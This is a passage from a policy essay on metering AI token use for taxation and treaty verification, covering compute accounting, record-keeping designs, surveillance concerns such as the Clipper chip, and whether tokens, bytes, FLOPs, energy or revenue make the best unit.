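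| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak tokens per chip per second | 1.98 × 10^15 / 1.4 × 10^11 | about 14,100 |
| Peak tokens for the cluster per day | 14,100 × 4,000 × 86,400 | 4.89 trillion |
| Tokens per day at 50% utilisation | half the peak | 2.44 trillion |
| Tokens the owner declares | assumed | 1.80 trillion |
| Chip-hours measured | 4,000 × 24 | 96,000 |
| Chip-hours accounted for | 96,000 × 1.80 / 2.44 | about 70,700 |
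| Unexplained chip-hours | 96,000 − 70,700 | about 25,300 |

The gap is 26% of the cluster's time, equal to about 1,050 chips working all day. A verifier would have good reason to ask about it, because if those chips were training a model at the same speed, they would do about 9 × 10^22 operations a day and pass the EU's threshold in about 111 days.

But the gap does not prove that any training took place. If the true utilisation was 37%, the declared tokens would account for the whole day. An honest company could easily run at 37% if its customers send fewer requests at night, if it processes requests in small batches to answer quickly, or if its customers want long outputs, which use the chips less efficiently than long inputs. A verifier who assumes high utilisation will therefore accuse honest companies, and lowering the assumption to avoid this would let cheats hide some training. Baker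 and colleagues suggest estimating the highest utilisation achievable in practice and helping companies reach it.

The absence of a gap proves even less if the verifier has not checked the declarations. Suppose the owner declares that the 70-billion-parameter model produced all 2.44 trillion tokens, and the accounts balance, but a model a tenth of the size actually produced half of them. At the same utilisation, that half needed only a tenth of the declared computation, which leaves 43,200 chip-hours, or 45% of the cluster, free for something else. An owner could also declare the same job twice, or submit code containing calculations that the chips never performed. The accounting depends on the third step, which the verifier might do by recomputing a sample of requests.

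The second version estimates operations from the chips' power use. It suits inference better than training, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and the verifier would have to separate the repeats from new work. The relation between power and operations also varies with the job, the temperature and the age of the chip. The same power reading may fit several jobs that need different numbers of operations, and an owner could claim whichever job left the most room for hidden work.

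In the third version, the verifier compares each chip's pattern of power use and data traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. An owner might evade this check by running a job in fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern. Baker and colleagues accept that measuring chips from outside will leave a margin of error, so this method works best for rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation.

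### Totals or evidence of each workload

People who want meters for safety disagree about how much the meters should record. Recording only totals is attractive because it reveals little about customers or trade secrets, and some rules need nothing more. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier enforcing a limit on how much computing power a country owns does not need to know how anyone uses it.

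Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting a secure processor next to each AI chip, where it could monitor the data going in and out. The processors would combine their records into a single statement, so an inspector could learn, for example, that a model's training stayed below an agreed number of operations without learning the exact number. The same design could produce more detailed statements if an agreement required them.

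Cankaya argues that totals such as a model's training compute, or the split between training and inference, are weak evidence of compliance with rules like those in the sample treaty. A verifier would need evidence that identifies every forward pass (each time the model processes its input to produce a result) and links it to the hardware and the time. Network taps would capture this evidence inside the data centre, and the verifier would receive only hashes of it. Later the verifier could pick hashes at random and require the owner to submit the matching data for examination in a sealed environment on the same site. Cankaya acknowledges that this is demanding and asks readers, "Do you think this is trying too much?"

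Despite the dispute, the two designs have much in common, since both leave the detailed records with the owner. Petrie and colleagues' total comes from such records on each device, and Cankaya's inspector sees hashes and results, not a log of everyone's requests. The dispute is mostly about which rules are worth having. A cap on use requires a total, although making that total trustworthy takes some evidence about individual jobs, as the example with the smaller model showed. Cankaya is right that a total can't be used to enforce a rule about approved models or forbidden uses.

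Many large models contain specialised parts called experts and use only some of them for each token. One intermediate option, which Ansari suggests, is to log which experts are active, since the pattern can distinguish kinds of work such as coding and recalling facts. No provider in Ansari's comparison offers these logs to customers, but Ansari thinks providers could do so within two or three years. The logs could help enforce a rule about broad categories of use without storing any text.

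Even complete evidence would not settle every case. Harack and colleagues point out that the same request to find weaknesses in a piece of software may be legitimate from a security company and criminal from a hacker. To enforce a rule against the criminal requests, the verifier would also need reliable information about who sent each one.

### What the records would have to contain

Harack and colleagues ask for an inference plan before the model runs and a transcript afterwards. The plan identifies the model and the hardware, and states which topics and users the owner will allow and how many tokens or how much computation. For a rule that only approved models may run, a short plan with the model's fingerprint and the hardware's identifiers might be enough. The transcript contains at least the model's fingerprint, the input and output tokens, and details such as the time. With the plan,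 the transcript and enough computing power, a verifier should be able to confirm that the transcript is correct.

Providers' usage records give only the number of tokens of each kind, whereas a transcript would need the tokens themselves, including the hidden reasoning.

Baker and colleagues want owners to declare their models, code and usage data, and to report how fully they used their hardware. Owners would also record the starting values for any random choices and store together all the requests that the chips processed as a group, so that a verifier can repeat a request exactly. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing this would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference, because running a large model on text costs far more than storing the text on disk.

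Customers who pay for a service that keeps none of their data pose a harder problem. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days, letting large customers hold their own logs, or exempting small customers. Exempting small customers would weaken compute accounting, since they might not notice if the chips' owner served them a smaller model and used the freed chips for something else.

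### How a treaty inspector's needs differ from a tax collector's

A tax office can tolerate some metering error because it can collect the missing tax later if it discovers the mistake. If a company has $1 billion in AI revenue and pays the Casar bill's starting rate of 3%, a meter that misses 5% of that revenue costs the government $1.5 million. If a treaty inspector's meter misses 5% of the computation in a cluster of 100,000 chips, it misses the work of 5,000 chips, which could pass the 10^25 threshold in about 23 days at the speed assumed above. Even if the inspector discovers the mistake later, the owner will still know how to build the resulting model.

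How much error a treaty can tolerate still depends on its purpose. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80% of a country's chips, and say that states might reasonably accept or reject the 20% gap, depending on why they made the agreement. One unlogged request hardly matters under a cap on total use. But if a treaty bans helping people make biological weapons, a small amount of use could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the verifier might have to examine a large share of all requests. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly to keep inspectors out of smaller businesses and people's own computers. Most of their methods would therefore miss a dangerous project on a few dozen chips.

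A tax office deals with companies that want to pay less but are subject to its country's courts, and it can check their reports against customers' invoices. Cankaya assumes that a treaty verifier faces a stronger opponent, a government working with all of its companies and with the best hackers in the world. That government, the prover, has as much reason to distrust the verifier, which may want to steal its models, so the meter has to satisfy both sides.

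Cankaya borrows a test from cryptography, which says that secret cheating is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a company can save $1.5 million in tax and the penalty is $15 million, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. With a treaty, the gain might be a lasting military advantage, and penalties such as sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. The chance of detection would therefore have to be much higher, although a state that cheats repeatedly has to escape detection every time.

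False alarms are also more dangerous for a treaty than for a tax, where a company can appeal a bill it disagrees with. Cankaya warns that an agreement between rival states will soon collapse if the verifier treats every software bug as cheating, but that the meter won't deter cheating if the prover can blame every discrepancy on a bug. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties.

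Companies may want to falsify the count in either direction. A company avoiding tax would report too few tokens, while one hiding a training project from compute accounting would report too many, to account for the computing power the project used. A company subject to both would have to pay tax on the tokens it invented, but this would be a weak deterrent. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the Casar bill's 2% rate on the 640 billion tokens missing from the earlier example would come to about $13,000 a day, and a government cheating on a treaty would be paying the tax to itself.

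The treaty meter would also have to report faster and could cost more. Quarterly totals may be enough for a tax office, but a treaty verifier wants short delays so that a violation cannot continue for long. The prover may prefer longer delays, because old data reveals less. Cankaya expects states to accept verification equipment if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A government that only wanted to collect a 2% or 3% tax would find it hard to justify spending close to 10%.

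## The case against a compulsory logging device

Some opponents of a compulsory meter think it is unnecessary because companies already keep records that would give a government the numbers it needs. Others think nobody should build it, because a channel that carries token counts to an authority could later carry much more information, either to the authority or to whoever breaks into it.

### Records that companies already keep

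A sale of tokens often leaves records in more than one company's accounts. *No Need to Reboot* (Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of selling access to a model, usually at a price per token. A company that owns both the model and the data centres can sell directly. A cloud company can resell someone else's model and pay the owner, often with a share of the revenue. Or the model's owner can sell through a cloud company's marketplace, where the cloud company typically collects the customer's payment, deducts its fees and passes on the rest.

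In the second and third arrangements, a tax office can compare two companies' records of the same sales. Suppose a cloud company resells $100 million of tokens and owes the model's owner 60% of that. If it hides $10 million of sales from a 3% tax, it saves $300,000. To keep its books consistent, it would also have to underpay the model's owner by $6 million, and the owner has far more reason than the tax office to look for the missing money. If the cloud company reports those sales to the owner but not to the tax office, an inspector can find the difference by asking both companies for their figures. Direct sales lack this check, although business customers still record what they paid.

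Cloud companies could also keep records for governments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. They would keep records, help verify what developers report, and in some cases enforce the rules by withdrawing service. Providers already know which chips a customer rented and for how long, because they bill for them. An earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), proposes a scheme like the one banks follow. Providers would have to identify who was behind any purchase of computing power above a threshold and report high-risk cases to the government.

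A sealed counter in a data centre could not identify the customer, so some of the work of identifying customers would remain even if every server had a meter. But Heim and Egan do not argue against meters, and their proposals mainly concern developing the most advanced models. The chip-hours on a cloud bill also give only an upper limit on a customer's token count.

### Existing taxes

Plowgian and colleagues at the accounting firm KPMG argue that governments don't need new taxes for generative AI either. Companies sell it much as they sell other software over the internet. Existing tax treaties and the US Treasury's final rules on classifying cloud transactions, issued in January 2025, already determine what kind of income a sale produces and which country may tax it.

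Their example of data centres shows how the old rules can work for a new industry. A multinational's data-centre subsidiary commonly earns a fixed percentage on top of its costs. If that percentage is 8%, a subsidiary with costs of $100 million a year reports a profit of $8 million. An AI data centre with costs of $500 million would report $40 million under the same rule, so the host country would have five times as much profit to tax without passing a new law.

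They also reject a robot tax, partly because nobody can define a robot. They ask whether a café that should pay tax on a machine that replaces its barista should also pay tax on one that grinds and presses the coffee but leaves the barista to serve it. They think such taxes address a problem that "may never arise", and that slowing growth to deal with it would be "at best premature and more likely foolhardy".

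KPMG is paid to advise taxpayers, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it. The argument is persuasive about how current law treats a sale of AI services, but weaker as a reply to people who want a token tax. Plowgian and colleagues leave open whether AI will upset the balance between taxes on labour and taxes on capital, which is the worry behind most of these proposals. They approve of the current rules because those rules tax income where the investment and productive work took place, whereas Irwin and colleagues want a token tax because it would raise money where the customers are. Defining a robot is also less of a problem for a token tax, since a provider can bill for tokens without knowing whose job they replaced.

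### How governments and economists count tokens now

Rosalsky (2026) reports in *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* that economists have begun using tokens to track AI's spread through the economy. They do this without meters, relying on data that companies choose to publish and on traffic through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of models.

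These sources cover very different shares of the market. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) cites OpenRouter data in which Chinese models handled 12.96 trillion tokens in the week to 5 April 2026 and American models handled 3.03 trillion. But OpenRouter's total for that week was 27 trillion, while Google's Gemini models were processing about 14 trillion tokens a day for outside developers at the end of 2025. The ranking therefore describes OpenRouter's customers, who may be unusually sensitive to price, rather than the two countries.

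China has an official total for token consumption. In March 2026 Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, which is in charge of data policy, announced that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day. State television's report, *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿* (陈, 2026), gives Liu's earlier figures as 100 billion at the start of 2024 and 100 trillion at the end of 2025. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 17)* (2026), a deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics repeated the March figure in April, which gives it more official backing but is not a second measurement.

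None of these accounts explains how anyone arrived at the number. The agency runs a compulsory survey, described in 国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), for which companies and public bodies fill in forms by 28 February covering the previous calendar year. The forms cover stored data, computing capacity and, for some firms, how many large AI models they have and how often people use them. They do not include token counts, and an annual survey could not have produced a figure for March that same month. The agency may have added up totals that the large companies sent it, but that is a guess.

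The national figure can at least be compared with the largest company's. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes daily token totals for its Doubao models. They passed 120 trillion in March 2026 after doubling in three months, according to 杨 (2026), *国产AI日均词元调用量激增*, in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. By June they had passed 180 trillion, according to *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (证券时报 [*Securities Times*], 2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts the national total for June above 500 trillion but does not name who compiled it. Subtracting ByteDance's figures leaves everyone else's use.

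| Trillion tokens a day | End of 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 140 | 500 |
| Doubao | about 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Everyone else | about 40 | 20 | 320 |

If all these numbers measured the same thing, combined use of all other Chinese models would have halved in three months and then grown sixteenfold in the next three. The published figures are rounded thresholds, but rounding cannot explain a swing of that size. Doubao's totals may include use outside China, or the June figure may include kinds of use that the March one left out. The June figure may also not be official, since speakers at a November press conference for the World Internet Conference, a large state-backed event, were still quoting March's 140 trillion, according to 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026).

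A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. The *Securities Times* article puts use of large models on China's public clouds at 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, or 5.3 trillion a day. The official daily figure rose from just over 1 trillion to 100 trillion during that year, according to the Fujian government (2026). If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the average would have been about 21 trillion a day, four times the public-cloud count. Much of the difference is probably use inside companies' own apps. Yang attributes most of ByteDance's total to AI-generated video, where a single clip can take tens of millions of tokens.

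The Chinese figures are good enough to show that use has grown enormously, but they would be useless for calculating a tax bill. Liu's agency seems to know that the groundwork is unfinished. 第一财经's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026) reports that Liu promised better standards for metering and billing tokens on 20 November 2026. A meter alone would not have solved this problem, because someone would still have had to decide which uses to include.

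### How supporters of metering answer

Supporters reply that existing records work because little depends on them yet. ByteDance now has a commercial reason to announce a large token count, but a token tax would give it a reason to report a small one. A government could not simply check company reports against its own statistics. The law behind China's survey forbids officials to use identifiable returns for anything except statistics, and statistical agencies elsewhere promise the same so that companies will answer honestly.

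Invoices also don't record free and internal use, which Casar's tax may cover. The scheme of Heim and colleagues has a further weakness under a treaty, because it relies on the cloud company being independent of the developer, and a state that wanted to cheat could instruct both.

For taxes, a trial could largely settle the disagreement. A tax authority could test the black-box count that Irwin and colleagues propose on a few large providers for three months. If the cloud companies' totals matched the providers' reports within the margin that auditors already accept for revenue, a compulsory device would be hard to justify. Large gaps, mostly in the providers' favour, should change the minds of people who trust existing records. The trial would need real money at stake, because providers would otherwise have no reason to cheat.

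### A channel that somebody could widen

The second group of opponents objects that governments could use the meter for surveillance or censorship, even if a trial showed that it counted perfectly. To count tokens independently, a device has to sit where the text passes or take readings from the machine that processes it. Once every data centre has one, a government that wants to know what people ask, or to stop them asking, only has to change the software.

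If the authority can update the meter remotely, it can also expand what the meter reports, and so can anyone who steals its signing key. But a meter that nobody can update would keep any security flaws it shipped with.

Some published proposals already use metering to limit what chips can do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that supports building governance functions into AI chips, lists several in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Under one of them, "offline licensing", a chip needs a licence to run and measures how much work it has done. When it has used up the licensed amount, it slows down or switches off. CNAS proposes this openly, to stop the use of smuggled chips, so it is not a case of someone secretly extending a meter's function. But it does show that a device that measures a chip's use could be extended to limit it with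 little change.

Attackers have previously used official access channels that were set up for lawful purposes. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American phone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests.

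Governments have also widened the use of records without building a new device. From 2006 until Congress ended the programme in 2015, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, used secret court orders to collect in bulk the call records that phone companies kept largely for billing. This example supports the fear of surveillance, but it weakens the case for relying on existing records instead of a device, because a provider's token log is also a billing record and the provider often holds the text as well.

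### The Clipper chip

Opponents most often cite the precedent of the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The NSA had designed it to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the encrypted key for that call. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key, and decrypt the conversation.

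The receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the field had a valid 16-bit checksum. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until one passed. There are 65,536 possible checksums, and Blaze estimated that the search would take about 42 minutes on average with the prototype hardware. The user could then use the government's strong encryption with a field that didn't let the police decrypt the call. Private buyers were never required to use the chip, few wanted it, and the project had effectively ended by 1996.

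Clipper shows that a secret design can contain an elementary mistake that its makers overlook, and that people with something to hide may escape surveillance while everybody else bears the risk. It is not evidence that a counting device will turn into an eavesdropping device, because its designers intended it for eavesdropping from the start. CNAS also treats Clipper as the example to avoid. It prefers the model of the Secure Enclave, a security module in Apple's phones and computers that blocks unauthorised system software and protects the customer's data. But customers choose to buy Apple products, and the module does not report to a government.

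### Nvidia, Washington and Beijing

A similar dispute broke out over AI chips in 2025. In May, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, so that the government could detect smuggling. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking functions and said US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

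Nvidia denied it, and on 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that a hidden control in a chip is a permanent weakness that hostile actors will eventually find, and cited Clipper as a cautionary example. He said that the remote locating and wiping people accept on their phones is different, because those are software features the owner controls. In December Nvidia described monitoring software for data centres that can report where chips are, but customers would choose whether to install it. So the company objects to compulsory controls in the hardware, not to monitoring as such.

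Both sides had other interests in the dispute, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips. Their statements are still informative, because a compulsory meter would need chipmakers' cooperation or a way around them, and because China objected to a monitoring function that it only suspected existed. A treaty that relied on American-made counters in Chinese data centres would first have to overcome that suspicion. Token meters differ from location checks and off switches, but a foreign buyer may not care about the difference if all three report to Washington.

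### Whether a narrow meter would answer the objection

CNAS says that well-designed mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. Trusted execution environments, for instance, could let an outsider verify how someone is using a chip without seeing the code or the data. CNAS concedes that today's commercial versions would need much stronger protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and that deploying them too quickly could force a choice between security and usability. It also argues that the alternative may be worse, because a government that cannot check specific facts may resort to blanket export bans or more intrusive oversight.

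A designer can also physically limit how much a meter can send. The minimal meter described at the start reports four token totals of 8 bytes each, an 8-byte time, a 32-byte fingerprint of the log and a 64-byte signature, for a total of 136 bytes. A 500-token prompt is about 2,000 bytes of English text, so a device that could send only 136 bytes a month could not pass on people's conversations, whatever its software did.

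A logging device could still leak something small and valuable, such as a 32-byte encryption key disguised as the fingerprint in its report. The data centre's owner can prevent that by recalculating the fingerprint before the report goes out. The signature is harder to check because some signature methods use random digits, and a device could hide data in them.

This defence works well for a tax meter that reports totals, but less well for treaty systems like Cankaya's, which need the tokens themselves. Even if the tokens never leave the owner's site, the equipment has to copy them, and an attacker who broke into it might be able to read them.

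Opponents who mainly fear attackers could change their minds if a meter with a published design and a physically limited channel survived several years of open attempts to break it, with rewards for anyone who succeeded. Those who mainly fear governments would want evidence that no laboratory test could provide, such as a comparable compulsory device that had been used only for its original purpose through several changes of government and at least one security crisis. Some of them would reject even that, because the next legislature could still change the law.

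## Which unit to count: tokens, bytes, computation, energy or revenue

Legislators who make a meter compulsory have to define what it counts. An AI company decides how much text goes into a token. Rosalsky's comparison of the token to the kilowatt-hour therefore suits a tax law badly, because an electricity company cannot change the size of a kilowatt-hour.

The choice of unit also partly determines who pays. In Ramzanali's list of possible taxes, data-centre operators and cloud companies would pay those on electricity and cloud computing, while AI companies and their business customers would pay those on tokens and AI revenue. A tax collector wants a unit that tracks the economic value of AI's work, while a treaty inspector wants one that tracks how dangerous the work is. Both need a unit that outsiders can measure and the seller can't redefine.

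### One greeting under two tokenizers

OpenAI changed its tokenizer when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Its announcement, *Hello GPT-4o*, lists how many tokens the old and new tokenizers produced for the same short greeting in 20 languages. If a legislature charged a flat $1 per million tokens, each count below would also be the tax, in dollars, on a million copies of the greeting.

| Language | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer | Change in tax |
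|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | −11% |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 | −29% |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | −51% |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | −66% |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | −77% |

For the same two texts, the tax on the Gujarati greeting is more than five times the tax on the English one under the old tokenizer and 1.4 times under the new one.

The same text can take many more tokens in one language than in another. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa, Torr and colleagues, 2023) compared token counts for the same sentences translated into about 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Portuguese needed about 50% more tokens than English, which was among the smallest increases for any language. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed about 15 times as many tokens as English.

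Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that tokens "are not a standard unit of measurement", but the separate rates they propose would need revising with every new tokenizer. If an authority had set the Gujarati rate at a fifth of the English rate to equalize the tax, Gujarati speakers would have paid about a quarter as much as English speakers for the same text after OpenAI changed its tokenizer.

Irwin and colleagues worry more about differences between languages than between tokenizers. They expect the tax to push companies towards tokenizers that produce fewer tokens, which would save energy. That is partly right, since a model that generates fewer tokens usually does less computation. But a company could also add common phrases to its vocabulary as single tokens and pay less tax for the same service.

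Most of this trouble comes from charging a fixed sum per token. If the tax is instead a percentage of the price, a company that doubles both the size of its tokens and the price of each owes the same tax. The Oxford proposal and the token half of Casar's tax are both based on value in this way.

### Reasoning, caches, pictures and sound

A flat tax also treats very different kinds of token alike. Applied to the seven-cent request from the start, a charge of $1 per million tokens gives:

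| Kind of token | Number | Price | Flat tax | Tax as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 500 | $0.0020 | $0.0005 | 25% |
| Input read from the cache | 2,000 | $0.0004 | $0.0020 | 500% |
| Output, including reasoning | 3,300 | $0.0660 | $0.0033 | 5% |
| Total | 5,800 | $0.0684 | $0.0058 | 8.5% |

Legislators could exempt cached tokens, but they would then be relying on each provider's definition of "cached". Reasoning tokens are harder to deal with. If the law counts them, the tax depends heavily on how long the model reasons, which a provider can change overnight with a new default setting. Excluding them would leave most of the billed usage untaxed.

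Companies choose how to count tokens for sound and pictures. Google counts 32 tokens per second of audio, so a minute of speech comes to 1,920 tokens. At an ordinary pace of 150 words per minute, a transcript of that speech would be roughly 190 to 250 tokens. Under a flat tax per token, a customer who spoke a question would therefore pay eight to ten times as much as one who typed it. Some image generators start from random noise and refine the whole picture at once, so a meter would have no output tokens to count.

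The size of a flat rate is also easy to misjudge. Bloomberg Government reports that Tom Steyer, an investor who ran for governor of California, proposed charging a "fraction of a cent" on corporate AI use but gave no figure. An output token costs 0.002 cents at the Opus price used earlier, so a tax of even a hundredth of a cent per token would be five times the token's price.

### Bytes

Counting bytes, as Kelly's bill would, makes the count independent of the tokenizer. Leahey considers the bill's 10-kilobyte unit an odd choice for a tax on "computational processing". File size is a poor measure of the processing used to produce a file. A model that works for an hour and then answers "yes" delivers three bytes, while a five-megabyte video clip counts as 500 taxable units.

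It is unclear whether "generated data" in Roll Call's account includes hidden reasoning. At four bytes per token, the 300-token answer in the seven-cent request is 0.12 of a unit. Including the 3,000 reasoning tokens raises the total to 1.32 units, eleven times as much.

One advantage of bytes over tokens is that anyone can count the bytes in a text file without knowing which model wrote it. But the same content can take more bytes in one language than in another. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and a Gujarati letter takes three. Petrov and colleagues found that even models working on characters or bytes needed over four times as many of them to represent the same text in some languages as in others.

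A seller can also shrink the count by compressing the output. A minute of high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes up about 11 gigabytes uncompressed, or 1.1 million units. The same minute compressed for streaming might take up 37.5 megabytes, or 3,750 units. A regulator would have to specify the format for every kind of output before anyone could calculate the tax. The byte count would still not be a useful measure of danger, since a program that breaks into a hospital's computers can be smaller than a photo.

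### Computation

A tax on computation would charge for the arithmetic used to produce the output. According to the Cato Institute (2026), supporters of taxing computing power include Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, and the economist Simon Johnson, who sees such a tax as a sensible way to slow automation. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, opposes the idea in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) and traces it to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal for a robot tax.

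"Computing power" is a loose term. *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law for American states from the conservative group ALEC, defines it by processing speed, memory, data throughput, energy consumption and other factors. The broad definition suits a law that opposes taxes singling out AI and has to cover many possible taxes. A law that imposed such a tax would need a single measure, and the usual candidate is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

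Unlike a token count, a FLOP count reflects the size of the model. At about two operations per parameter per token, generating 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations on a model with 70 billion parameters and a tenth of that on one with 7 billion. The larger model is usually more capable and costs more to run. The EU's training threshold and Ord's exchange rate between training and inference are also expressed in FLOPs, so regulators who worry about dangerous capabilities already use the unit.

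Outsiders can't easily read the number of operations off a chip, as the difficulty with utilisation showed. The definition also has gaps. Companies can run models with numbers of 16, 8 or fewer bits, and an 8-bit operation uses fewer resources than a 16-bit one. They can also convert a model to whole numbers, so that most of its arithmetic involves no floating-point operations. American export controls on chips deal with this by including whole-number operations and multiplying the speed by the number of bits in each operation. But that formula rates what a chip can do, and a meter would have to apply a similar formula to the operations the owner actually ran.

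### The argument over FLOP taxes

Irwin and colleagues call a FLOP tax one of the most serious alternatives to their token tax, and accept that it may be easier to audit. In their example, a provider optimises a model so that generating 1,000 tokens of code for a website takes F/2 operations instead of F. The code displaces as much economic value as before, but the FLOP tax halves while the token tax stays the same. They conclude that tokens are the more stable measure of value.

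The conclusion depends on what else changes. Suppose the 1,000 tokens sell for 2 cents, and three possible taxes each raise 0.10 cents at the start: $1 per million tokens, a fixed charge per FLOP, and 5% of the price. The customer gets an equally good website in every row below, so a tax that tracked value perfectly would always raise 0.10 cents.

| What changes | Tax per token (cents) | Tax per FLOP (cents) | 5% of the price (cents) |
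|---|---|---|---|
| Half the computation, same price | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Half the computation, half the price | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A model twice the size needs only 500 tokens, at twice the price per token | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The model generates 5,000 reasoning tokens before it writes the code | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The argument holds in the top row, where the provider keeps the savings. If competition forces the provider to pass them on to customers, only a tax of a fixed sum per token stays constant. The percentage tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would halve, as would the FLOP tax.

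The larger model in the third row is the reverse of their example. It builds the site correctly in fewer tokens, so the per-token tax halves while the FLOP tax is unchanged. Long reasoning is a problem for all three taxes, because each rises sixfold for the same website.

A fixed charge per token also becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. A charge of $1 per million tokens is 5% of a $20 price but 50% of a $2 price. If prices fell quickly, legislators would have to keep cutting the charge to avoid taxing cheap models out of use.

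Irwin and colleagues also argue that tokens capture differences between deployments, such as fine-tuned models, that FLOPs miss. But a token count alone does not identify the model either. The usage record identifies it, and an authority could attach the same information to a FLOP count.

They rate the risk to innovation as high for a FLOP tax and low for a token tax. This is puzzling for inference, because a FLOP tax would reward engineers for halving the computation. The rating makes more sense if the tax also covers training, because developing a model would then cost more. Johnson, who wants to slow automation, might see higher costs as part of the tax's purpose.

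If a treaty capped the number of operations a country could run each day, an optimisation that halved the computation per token would let the country do twice as much AI work without breaking the rule. That optimisation would not loosen a cap on tokens, but such a cap would loosen whenever models became able to do more with each token. Either cap would need regular revision.

Irwin and colleagues would welcome a hybrid of a token tax and a FLOP tax. Using FLOPs to check the token count seems more useful than taxing both, since a second tax would need its own definitions and create its own loopholes.

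### Energy

Electricity is much easier to measure, since utilities already meter it and AI companies can't change the definition of a kilowatt-hour. Andrea Salinas, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, has introduced a bill to charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity, according to Leddy. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on AI companies based partly on the energy their data centres use, Osmonbekov reports.

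Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that all American data centres used that much electricity in 2023, including those that handle email, bank records and films, so the tax is in effect on data centres in general. To tax only AI, an inspector would need separate readings for the AI servers and a rule for dividing the electricity used for cooling between them and the other servers.

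A rule about which equipment to count can change the energy figure considerably. *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) puts the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.10 watt-hours counting only the active AI chips. The larger figure adds the rest of the server, idle machines kept in reserve, and the building's overheads.

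The same study found that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. At Salinas's rate, the tax on a million prompts would have dropped from about $79 to $2.40, though nothing suggests that the value of the answers fell by as much. Energy therefore has the weakness that Irwin and colleagues see in FLOPs, but to a greater degree, because better chips also reduce the energy per operation.

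Revenue from an energy tax also goes to the country that hosts the data centre rather than the customer's country, which defeats one of the main purposes of the Oxford proposal. For a treaty, the tie to a location is an advantage, because a large cluster's power supply is hard to hide. However, a power reading can't show whether the chips are training a model to design weapons or answering homework questions.

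### Revenue, and the higher of two measures

Revenue is the most familiar base. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% federal tax on revenue from model use and called it a "reasonable solution to the problem". Companies already calculate revenue, and auditors check it. Revenue also tracks value fairly well, because customers rarely pay more for a service than they think it is worth. It doesn't work as a measure of free or internal use, or of AI sold as part of something else.

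Casar would tax token value or revenue, whichever is higher. In a *New York Times* interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, he says the rule is meant to stop companies "rapidly changing the definition of a token". According to Leddy, the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. That definition could cover almost anything a computer handles.

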